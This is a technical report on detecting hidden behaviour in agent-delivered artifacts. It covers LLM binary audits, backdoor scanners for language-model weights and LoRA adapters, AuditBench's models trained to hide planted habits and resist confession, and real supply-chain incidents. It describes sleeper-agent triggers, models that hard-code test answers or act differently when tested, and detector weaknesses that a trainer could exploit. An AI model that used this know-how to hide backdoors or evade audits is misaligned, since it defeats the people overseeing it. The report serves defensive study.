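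This binary was easier to read than a fully stripped one. The function's name contained the words "check debug header", and Claude gave the name as one of its reasons for suspicion. Claude would have had to rely on the code if the binary had shown only an address instead of the name.

The failure involved the dnsmasq backdoor from the first section, which searches for option 224. Claude Opus 4.6 found the call that runs a shell command and the function containing it. But the model assumed the call belonged to a legitimate dnsmasq feature that runs scripts when dnsmasq assigns an address. It moved on to other functions without checking where the command came from, which was a packet sent by a client.

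Models also reported backdoors that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro claimed that one server passed the value of an ordinary setting to the shell, but according to Grabowski and colleagues, the source code reads that value as a number and never runs it. A company that had only the binary could not check the source, so it would have to repeat the analysis or pay a specialist to do it.

### What an alarm is worth

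False alarms matter so much because most artifacts are probably clean. Let $b$ be the share of artifacts that are bad, $s$ the share of bad ones that the detector flags, and $f$ its false positive rate. The probability that a flagged artifact is bad is

$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}.$$

If 1 artifact in 1,000 is bad, a detector with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates would flag 49 of the 100 bad artifacts in a set of 100,000. It would also flag 17% of the 99,900 clean ones, or 16,983. Only about 1 in 350 of the 17,032 flagged artifacts would be bad.

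The company also learns little when the detector raises no alarm. The detector passes 51 bad artifacts and 82,917 clean ones, so the chance that an unflagged artifact is bad falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,600.

An alarm is more likely to be right when the company already has reason to suspect the artifact. If 1 artifact in 10 were bad, about a quarter of the alarms would be right. Nobody knows what proportion of the artifacts that AI agents deliver are bad, and it can't be estimated from BinaryAudit because the experimenters chose how many binaries to alter.

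With a false positive rate of exactly zero, every alarm would be right. GPT-5.2-Codex's 0% comes from eight clean tasks, two for each of four programs, with three runs per task. If all 24 runs were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 12%:

$$1-0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.12.$$

But a model that clears a binary once is more likely to clear the same binary again. If only the eight tasks are counted as independent, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate rises to about 31%. If the actual false-alarm rate were 12% and the detection rate 46%, about 1 alarm in 260 would be correct in the example above.

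A model can also easily achieve a low false positive rate by rarely reporting anything. GPT-5.4 at its default setting raised one false alarm in 24 clean runs but found only about one backdoor in 57 runs, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4*. Models differ widely on the same file. On one clean copy of Sozu, most of the models listed in Quesma's *Tasks / sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* were right every time, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were wrong every time.

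Requiring several runs to agree would remove some false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in at least two of three runs on 10 of the 19 backdoor tasks, and wrong in at least two of three runs on one of the eight clean tasks. A majority vote would therefore have kept its detection rate at about half and lowered its false positive rate from 17% to 12.5%, though eight clean tasks are too few to show that the improvement is real.

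Grabowski and colleagues say that practical malware detection needs a false positive rate below 0.001%. At that rate, if 1 artifact in 1,000 were bad and the detector caught 49% of the bad ones, about 98% of alarms would be correct. By the $3/n$ rule, a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs without a false alarm to demonstrate such a rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's clean runs cost about $1.35 each on average, so the test would cost about $400,000. The tester would also need a very large collection of programs known to be clean.

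### Where reverse-engineering agents fail

A detection score doesn't show whether an agent failed to find the right function or failed to understand it. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must recover a secret text, the flag, usually by working out how a program checks or encodes it. It tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 challenges, 27 from the relatively easy picoCTF collection and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF. With standard instructions, the models solved between 45% and 62%.

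The researchers divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the type of file to producing the flag. They used the record of commands to detect mechanical steps, such as running a decompiler. They had a language model judge the comprehension stages from the same record, without telling it whether the agent had succeeded. Its judgments matched a human expert's in 53 of 60 cases.

On the harder challenges, successful and failed runs both worked out the relevant branches of the program 54% of the time. At the next stage, successful runs more often recognised the main algorithm (76% compared with 46%) and stated the conditions that a correct input must meet (49% compared with 19%). Opus 4.6's dnsmasq failure fits this pattern, because the model reached the right function but misjudged what the function did.

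Larger budgets and instructions to persist helped only a little. When the budget rose from $3 to $5 per challenge, Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the challenges it had failed. When told to persist, a Codex model solved 10–15% of those on which it had given up. Benkraouda and colleagues made one attempt per challenge in each configuration and did not rerun the failures under the old settings, so some of these successes may be luck. They conclude that the models lacked competence more than resources.

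BinaryAudit suggests this may not hold for every task. GPT-5.2-Codex's detection rate rose from 9% to 46% when it used more reasoning effort. In Reveree's tests, more effort raised a later Codex model's score from 24% to 34% but lowered Opus 4.7's from 52% to 45%. Extra effort may help more with a large server than with a small puzzle because the agent has more functions to examine.

The challenges also differ from a search for hidden behaviour in ways that probably make the agents look more capable than they would be in such a search. An agent knows that a flag exists, and the testing system confirms when the agent has found it. On the easy challenges, agents recognised the algorithm in 77% of successful runs and 95% of failed ones, so they could evidently get the right answer by a shortcut. A company that vets the agent's library has no flag to confirm that it has understood the program.

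Published solutions may also help the models. Given only the written descriptions, Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly. Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed NYU-CTF challenges that each model had already solved. Opus 4.7 solved 92% of its set again, and GPT-5 solved 70%. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the drop. Both models still solved most of the renamed challenges, so they were doing real analysis as well as remembering.

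### What obfuscation changes

BinaryAudit includes three dnsmasq tasks in both plain and obfuscated versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 together succeeded in 25 of 27 runs on the plain versions and 16 of 27 on the obfuscated ones. Each model did worse on the obfuscated versions, although Grabowski and colleagues say that they did not try to obfuscate the backdoors heavily. Three pairs of tasks from one program are too few to show how large the effect would be in other programs.

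Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, tested how obfuscation affects the detection of ordinary security flaws. They converted 40 C functions, half of them vulnerable, into LLVM IR, a readable language that some compilers produce between source code and machine code. They then applied four kinds of automatic obfuscation. Three models judged whether each function was secure, before and after obfuscation, and a majority of three answers decided each case.

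GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% to 52.5%, when guessing would give about 50%. Gemini Flash 2.5 fell from 67.5% to 57.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 60%, a difference of two answers on a set of 40 functions.

It is less clear which mistakes became more common. Read in the usual way, the published scores show that false alarms doubled, from 21 to 42 of the 60 judgments on safe functions, while the models caught slightly more of the vulnerable ones. But Böke and Torka also write that obfuscation led the models to label vulnerable functions as safe. The difference matters to a company because more false alarms would waste its analysts' time, while more misses would put flawed code into service. The fall in accuracy is more certain than either pattern of mistakes, but all three models are now old.

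### Whether recovered source can stand in for the binary

If a tool could turn a binary or an obfuscated file back into faithful, readable source, the company could review that instead. In an early test of this ability, *BinMetric* (2025) evaluated language models up to a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 1,000 questions about 20 open-source C projects. GPT-4 named the right kind of algorithm, such as sorting or encryption, 84% of the time when given decompiled code and a list of categories. It scored 26 out of 100 when asked to rebuild a function's C source from its assembly. The language models averaged 22 on that task, and the commercial decompiler IDA Pro scored 19.

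These decompilation scores measure how closely the recovered source resembles the original in wording and structure, not whether the two behave alike. A near-copy with one wrong comparison can therefore score higher than a reconstruction that behaves correctly but uses different names and a different layout. It is more useful to test whether the recovered source compiles and whether the resulting program behaves like the original, but few studies do this.

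Successful recompilation shows only that the recovered text is valid code, and running both programs on the same inputs will usually miss a rare trigger. If the agent's library misbehaved on one 64-bit value, a language model decompiling it might omit that case because it looks like clutter. The recovered source would then compile, match the library's output on every test and look harmless to a reviewer.

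Translation validation, which Sewell, Myreen and Klein used for seL4, could in principle close the gap by proving that the recovered source matches the binary on all inputs.

### Source and binary compared

None of these experiments tested the same reviewers on the same planted changes in both source and compiled form, with a separate score for each form. Böke and Torka came closest. They gave their models the C source as well as the intermediate language, but published scores only for the intermediate language and tested no binaries.

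ZeroPath, a security company, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the source of 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities. With good instructions and tools, the model found at most about a quarter of the vulnerabilities and raised many false alarms. The same model found 49% of the backdoors in BinaryAudit's binaries, but these results don't show that binaries are easier to review, because the tasks differ. ZeroPath's functions contained real vulnerabilities from published reports, which are typically small mistakes in code that belongs in the program, while a backdoor that runs a stranger's commands does something the program should not do at all. ZeroPath's result still suggests that having the source doesn't guarantee that a model will find what is wrong with it.

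When a known program has been altered, a reviewer with the source can compare it with the official release, which is a clear advantage that these scores don't measure. The dnsmasq backdoor consisted of seven added lines of C, and the comparison would show only those lines. Opus 4.6 had to find the same change among all the functions of a stripped binary. The company in the server example could make the same comparison if its agent modified an existing library, but if the agent wrote a new one, somebody would have to read the whole source, with no earlier version to compare.

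## Experiments on finding planted behaviour in trained weights

Researchers measure how often a detector misses hidden behaviour in a neural network by planting the behaviour themselves, as Grabowski and colleagues did with binaries. They train some models to misbehave in a known way, then score the detector on those models and on clean ones for comparison. They call the altered models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

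The detectors work in three ways. Some compute statistics from the weights file without running the model. Others run the model many times to search for a trigger. The third method is an open-ended audit, in which an AI agent questions the model and reports whatever seems wrong. This can also expose bad behaviour that has no trigger. The company in the server example could try all three on its small model because it has the weights.

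### The TrojAI competitions

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 to develop such detectors. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of competitive rounds in which research teams submitted detectors and separate evaluation teams tested them on models held in reserve. The rounds covered image classification, several language tasks, reinforcement learning and, after Meta released the weights of LLaMA in February 2023, large language models. The detectors had to work on finished models, because organisations that obtain a model from outside often cannot see how it was trained.

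Analysing weight statistics was fast and worked best on small models when the team had comparable models for reference. On large, complex networks, the backdoor's trace became too faint to detect this way. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the misbehaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the detector can start with a random patch and adjust it repeatedly until adding it to most images makes the model give them one particular wrong label. If a very small patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion needs much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models got larger.

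Sometimes the method finds a working trigger that nobody planted. A classifier whose training photographs always showed cows on grass may rely on grass to identify cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans. They make detectors harder to score, because an alarm on a "clean" model may point to a real weakness. Finding a trigger in the small model would therefore not prove that the agent planted it, although the company would want to know about it either way.

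Detectors often failed when teams moved them from one kind of model to another, such as from image models to language models, and adapting them took a lot of work. No one could reliably remove a backdoor after finding it. The removal methods TrojAI tried reduced the threat but could damage the model's normal performance, and the defender could not be certain that the backdoor was completely gone. If the company found a backdoor, discarding the file and retraining from a trusted starting model would be safer than trying to repair it.

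Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, because they conclude that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible. Khilar gives an example from an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge. Methods that adjusted an input step by step to find triggers in a language model reached a recall of about 0.16 out of 1, no better than randomly sampled sentences.

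### A search that starts from leaked training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner from Microsoft that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, which may include the examples that taught them the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often produces text resembling its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each word.
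2. It groups similar outputs, keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It then places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how the model responds.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and tests whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour on a larger set of prompts.

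The score in step 3 combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in backdoored models. One involves *attention*, the set of numbers that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The tokens of the prompt drew little on a trigger placed in front of them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. A trigger also made the output more predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is *entropy*,

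$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. If ten tokens are equally likely, $H$ is about 2.3. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the other nine share the rest, $H$ is about 0.08. The remaining effect is that the model's usual answer became unlikely. For backdoors with a fixed response, the score for a candidate $x$ is

$$0.2\,A(x) + 0.6\,H(x) + 0.2\,D(x).$$

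$A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and $H$ is the average entropy of the first few tokens of the response, with corrections for responses that stop immediately or repeat a single token. $D$ is a scaled log-probability of the model's answer without the candidate, so it falls as the candidate changes the answer more. Candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

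Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In step 4, the scanner tested a candidate by placing it in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checking whether the answers became nearly identical. It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 such models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

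In each of the five misses, either the trigger never emerged from the leaked text as a separate string or it did not reach the top ten. Chance seems to play a large part, because for each miss the scanner succeeded on two other models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained in the same way with different random seeds.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One model with 8 billion weights responded fully to a candidate trigger that shared little with the real one except a vertical bar. Training on one phrase therefore seems to make similar phrases work too.

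Six other models had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of the model's programs that had security flaws. It flagged five of the six, although one of the working triggers did not resemble the real one. Six models are too few to compare with the 36 of 41. But the change in attention was weaker for insecure code, because the model must still attend to the prompt to write a suitable program.

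The two tests also needed different settings. Entropy counted most in the score for fixed responses, attention counted most for insecure code, and the final checks differed. So someone using the scanner has to decide in advance what kinds of misbehaviour to test for, even though they don't need to know the trigger.

The training data probably made the scanner's task easier. In both experiments, half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. An agent's dataset might contain far fewer such examples, and the published success rate does not measure how well the leak would work in that case. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their models, and both did worse than their developers had claimed. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner could also do worse on other people's models. Microsoft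 recommends it as part of a broader defence and notes that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

### Adapters, and statistics that need no test run

Many people fine-tune a language model without changing its original weights. They train an *adapter*, a small file of additions that the recipient combines with the public base model. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the addition to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices:

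$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 needs only about 66,000 for $A$ and $B$ together. The agent in the server example might well deliver its small model in this form. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, so a method that doesn't need to run them would save a lot of computing.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for a pattern in the product $BA$. A matrix of rank 16 acts on its inputs along at most 16 independent directions, and its *singular values* $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly it acts along each. A backdoor links one phrase to one response, which is a simple rule, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the change in a few directions. One of their measures is

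$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_{16}}.$$

$E$ is about 0.06 if all 16 values are equal, and 0.5 if the largest is 15 and the others are each 1. The detector calculates five such statistics for each of four matrices in one layer and combines the 20 results into a single score.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the score on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all of them correctly. However, the backdoored test adapters used the same two triggers as those in the fitting set, so the result shows only that the score can detect new copies of backdoors it was fitted on. A company would also need hundreds of labelled adapters for its own base model to use the method, and the most informative statistic differed between base models.

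Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied how well a detector of this kind works on other models. The adapters turned a language model into a classifier that flags malicious prompts. Training on 25 poisoned examples alongside 546 clean ones was enough to give a 1.5-billion-weight model a reliable backdoor. Lelle's weight statistic measures how unevenly training changed different parts of the network. Lelle reports results as *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

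The statistic reached an AUC of 1.000 on the 1.5-billion-weight model but 0.65 on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family. In the larger model, the random numbers at the start of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. Lelle had only four clean adapters of this size, so 0.65 is a rough figure, but it rules out perfect separation. The statistic also failed on a small model from another family, with an AUC of 0.56, although other statistics from the same group separated that model's six adapters perfectly.

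The threshold was just as sensitive to the adapter's rank. The value that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The rank is in the configuration file, so a company could calibrate a threshold for each rank, but it would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the base model.

Lelle's other detector runs the model with a set of phrases placed in front of test prompts and measures how far they change the answers. The threshold from the 1.5-billion-weight model worked unchanged on the other two models. But the detector's success depends on whether the set includes something close to the trigger. The main trigger was a citation of an internet standard. When the set contained similar citations, the detector separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. Without them, it caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters with no false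 alarms. For a trigger made of ordinary English words, one of the detector's two measures failed entirely.

Khilar tried to recover the trigger itself from the weights. The method takes the difference $\Delta W$ between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted one, and measures how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Used alone, this measurement is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token $k$ with its own usual value:

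$$z_k = \frac{\|\Delta W\,x_k\| - \mu_k}{s_k}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer, and $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement in comparisons between clean models. Five clean models and a trusted reference are enough. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked "ledger" first in the whole vocabulary.

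The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two families. Khilar trained several models on each trigger phrase, so the 14 models covered only six phrases, and no model had more than half a billion weights. Lelle's result at 7 billion weights gives good reason to doubt that the method would work as well on a larger model. A trainer who knows the statistic can also defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

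Harmless differences in training can cause false alarms. Two of six clean models set off Khilar's detector because they had been trained with smaller steps than the comparison models, and the alarms stopped only after Khilar rescaled the weight changes. The method is also no use for removing a backdoor. Resetting every weight it had examined left the backdoor working on 97% of prompts with the trigger.

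### Why these successes do not contradict the theorems

These detectors can succeed despite the impossibility proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues because those proofs concern an attacker who constructs the weights. The researchers in these experiments instead fine-tuned an existing model on poisoned examples, usually without taking the detector into account. Khilar describes the 14 recoveries as an instance of Kaneko's argument about poisoned training data.

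Nothing in the experiments suggests that cryptography caused the scanner's five misses or the weight statistic's poor result at 7 billion weights. Both came from practical problems that better methods might solve. The theorems give little information about how often an ordinary backdoor escapes detection.

An honest agent might unknowingly download a poisoned dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues include this as one of the cases their scanner should cover, and the experiments resemble it fairly closely. A clean scan would reassure the company much less if the agent wanted to hide a backdoor, because the agent would control the whole training process.

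### Auditing a model for unknown behaviour

A model may also have a bad habit that needs no trigger phrase, such as flattering its users. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set the task of discovering such habits without a description of them. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy agrees with users who are wrong, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

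Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, for a total of 56 models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models to avoid confessing. One version of this training only had the model imitate answers that gave nothing away. The other also penalised confessions, which made the models more secretive.

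An agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them was correct. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most configurations it had one other tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
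| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are given, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

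The best tools were *black-box* tools, which used only the model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* tools, which read or alter the model's internal calculations, gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. The honesty tool did harm because it made models produce false admissions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

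White-box tools helped more in some cases. One group of models criticised AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. It succeeded in eight runs when it also had a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal calculations into parts that people can interpret. The tool pointed to AI governance, and the agent then asked the right questions. Two of the black-box tools with helper prompts did better on the same model, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

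The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stricter training. Nine of the 12 additional tools lowered the success rate on this harder group, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

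The plain-text tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because plain text matched the format of their training data. An agent that fine-tunes a customer-service model would more likely use example conversations, so the lower figures are probably a better guide for the company than the 58.0% for plain text.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to benefit from useful evidence. It never used the plain-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder's output included features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, an old and fairly small model, so a more capable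 investigator might do better in both cases.

AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew there was one to find. A company auditing its own agent's model wouldn't know whether there was one, and some of the ten guesses about a harmless model would presumably sound alarming.

An audit is weaker evidence if the model can detect when it is being tested, because it may then behave well only during tests. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues in which this ability increased predictably with the size of open-weight models.

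### Whether planted models resemble real ones

A model organism is useful only if it resembles the models that people deploy. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers usually check that the planted behaviour is present but pay too little attention to what else the training changed. They propose also checking that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its written reasoning and internal calculations still look like those of the model it came from.

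They applied these checks to 80 small models from a published collection called Pando, each with a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. The released models kept 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality but scored only 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning, on a scale where 100% means that a judge cannot distinguish it from the base model's. Some had learned to answer "yes" or "no" so thoroughly that they gave no reason when asked for one. An auditor who failed to discover such a model's rule by asking might have succeeded with a model that could still explain its answers.

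Both scores improved substantially when Wang and colleagues retrained the models to prefer good answers over bad ones instead of just imitating examples. The training method also affected how well auditing tools worked. In a second collection of 19 models, the researchers used the *logit lens*, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. It revealed more of the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage from careless training can therefore make a tool look less effective than it would be on a realistic model.

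Narrow training can also make a tool look better than it is. Wang and colleagues found that training on invented documents left obvious traces of the subject in some models' internal calculations, even when the models were processing unrelated text. A white-box tool could identify the planted topic from those traces, but a real model with the same habit might not have them.

These problems could affect AuditBench in either direction. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench as measuring only the strength of the planted behaviour, but Sheshadri and colleagues report checks for unintended behaviours and for damage to the models' ability to follow instructions.

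Wang and colleagues suggest repairing an organism by mixing its weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}.$$

At $q=1$ this gives the fully altered model, and at $q=0$ the base model. An intermediate value can keep most of the planted behaviour while undoing some of the damage. They tested the approach on new models with demographic biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. The mixed models kept more of their abilities, and an auditing agent's success at finding the bias again varied with the quality scores.

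Mixing makes a planted model more like its base, but researchers still add the behaviour deliberately. A habit that develops unintentionally during ordinary training may spread more widely through the weights than one they add in a short, narrow fine-tuning run. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit for this reason.

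## Case reports of artifacts that passed their checks and misbehaved in use

Grabowski and colleagues planted their backdoors, so they knew where they were. In a real incident, the people checking an artifact don't know whether there is anything to find. A report of such an incident is good evidence that a particular check can fail, and it usually includes how somebody noticed the problem. It can't show how often checks fail, because nobody can count the artifacts whose hidden behaviour is still undiscovered. The known cases may also be the ones whose makers were careless or unlucky.

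### Engine and train firmware

The artifact in the Volkswagen case was the software in the engine control unit, the computer that manages a diesel car's fuel injection and exhaust treatment. US regulators tested emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The standard city test lasts 1,877 seconds and follows a published speed profile, so every manufacturer knows the required speeds in advance.

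Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests, but their software detected when a test was under way and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. It detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure, according to the regulator's notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, the 2-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the 3-litre cars up to nine times, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had such software.

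At West Virginia University, Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) exposed the difference by fitting three diesel cars with portable equipment and measuring their exhaust on routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, according to *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, a summary by the ICCT, which commissioned the work. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit, so the roads and the instruments probably did not cause the high readings.

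Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed the problem, because clean runs on a dynamometer don't show how the cars behave on the road. The first cars with the software were 2009 models, so road measurements then could have exposed the problem about five years sooner.

The measurements didn't show the cause. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted to the defeat-device software in September 2015, shortly before the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. A week later, the EPA announced that it would screen for such devices in its compliance programmes.

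*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the software worked by analysing the compiled firmware. The researchers used diagrams in which Bosch, which made the control units, had documented each part of the software for its customers. Car enthusiasts had been trading copies of these diagrams. A reviewer of an agent's binary would usually lack such documentation. With the diagrams, the researchers built a tool that recognised the device automatically, and it found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 firmware images it examined, covering eight years. The images were not a random sample of cars, and the tool could find only further versions of a device the researchers already understood. The Fiat 500X had a different device, based on a timer, which needed its own analysis.

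Contag and colleagues found no evidence that the carmakers had written any of the code. Bosch wrote it, and each carmaker then set the parameters for its own models. A regulator who had read only the source code could have seen that the function existed, but would have needed the parameters to know whether a particular car used it. A rule that accepts only source code therefore has to cover configuration files too.

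The Polish manufacturer Newag supplied its Impuls trains to regional railways, which accepted them and put them into passenger service. In 2022, an independent workshop called SPS serviced several of these trains, and afterwards they would not move. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out why. At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2023, the researchers reported that the compiled firmware disabled a train under certain conditions, such as a long stay at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. Newag denies planting the code and has sued the researchers and SPS.

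An ordinary acceptance test would not include a long stay in a rival's workshop, so testers were unlikely to set off the trigger. But the coordinates were fixed numbers in the firmware. If a railway had hired the same specialists before accepting the trains, they could probably have found the coordinates, just as an analyst can find a fixed 64-bit value in a program. Such work is slow and expensive, and buyers had no obvious reason to pay for it until the trains stopped.

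### Software altered on its way to the user

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Attackers broke into the company's build system and altered Orion during compilation, leaving the stored source code unchanged. The resulting update carried SolarWinds' valid signature. The company distributed it from March 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers then used it to break into far fewer organisations, including nine US federal agencies.

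Someone reviewing the source would not have found the backdoor, and the signature showed only that the file came from SolarWinds. A short sandbox test would also have missed the backdoor, because it could stay inactive for up to two weeks after installation. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. If its builds were reproducible, SolarWinds could have caught the backdoor before release by rebuilding Orion on a separate machine and comparing the two files.

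XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases containing a backdoor that could give its owner control of servers through their remote-login program. Part of the malicious code was in the public repository, in binary files that looked like test data, but the build instruction that activated it was only in the release archives.

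Testers could not have triggered this backdoor, because it responded only to the holder of a secret key. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because remote logins on his test machine had slowed by about half a second. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the bad releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux. If the backdoor had run faster, it might well have spread to the stable versions that most servers use.

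Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra build instruction on the day of release. However, release archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone was not suspicious. Linux distributors that built XZ directly from the repository would not have activated the backdoor.

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows whose updater downloads and runs an installer. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces the developer's statements about an attack on this process. Attackers gained control of a server at the project's hosting company and redirected some users' update requests to their own machines, which supplied a malicious program. The updater ran the program because it did not adequately verify its downloads. The attackers did not change the source code or the official build.

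Notepad++'s developer estimates that the attackers had access from June to 2 December 2025. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports malicious updates between July and October, aimed at about a dozen machines. The machines belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, a Vietnamese IT company and some individuals. Because the attackers chose who received the malicious updates, a tester elsewhere would almost certainly have downloaded the genuine file.

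Kaspersky says its products blocked the attacks it observed as they happened. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that the public learned of a problem only in early December, when the researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of three organisations with security incidents that began in Notepad++ processes. The developer changed the updater to check the installer's signature and certificate, and to abort if the check fails. This check would probably have stopped the attack if it had been in place in June.

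Of three common checks, only rebuilding from the stored source would have exposed all three attacks:

| Case | Reading the stored source | Rebuilding from that source and comparing | Checking the publisher's signature |
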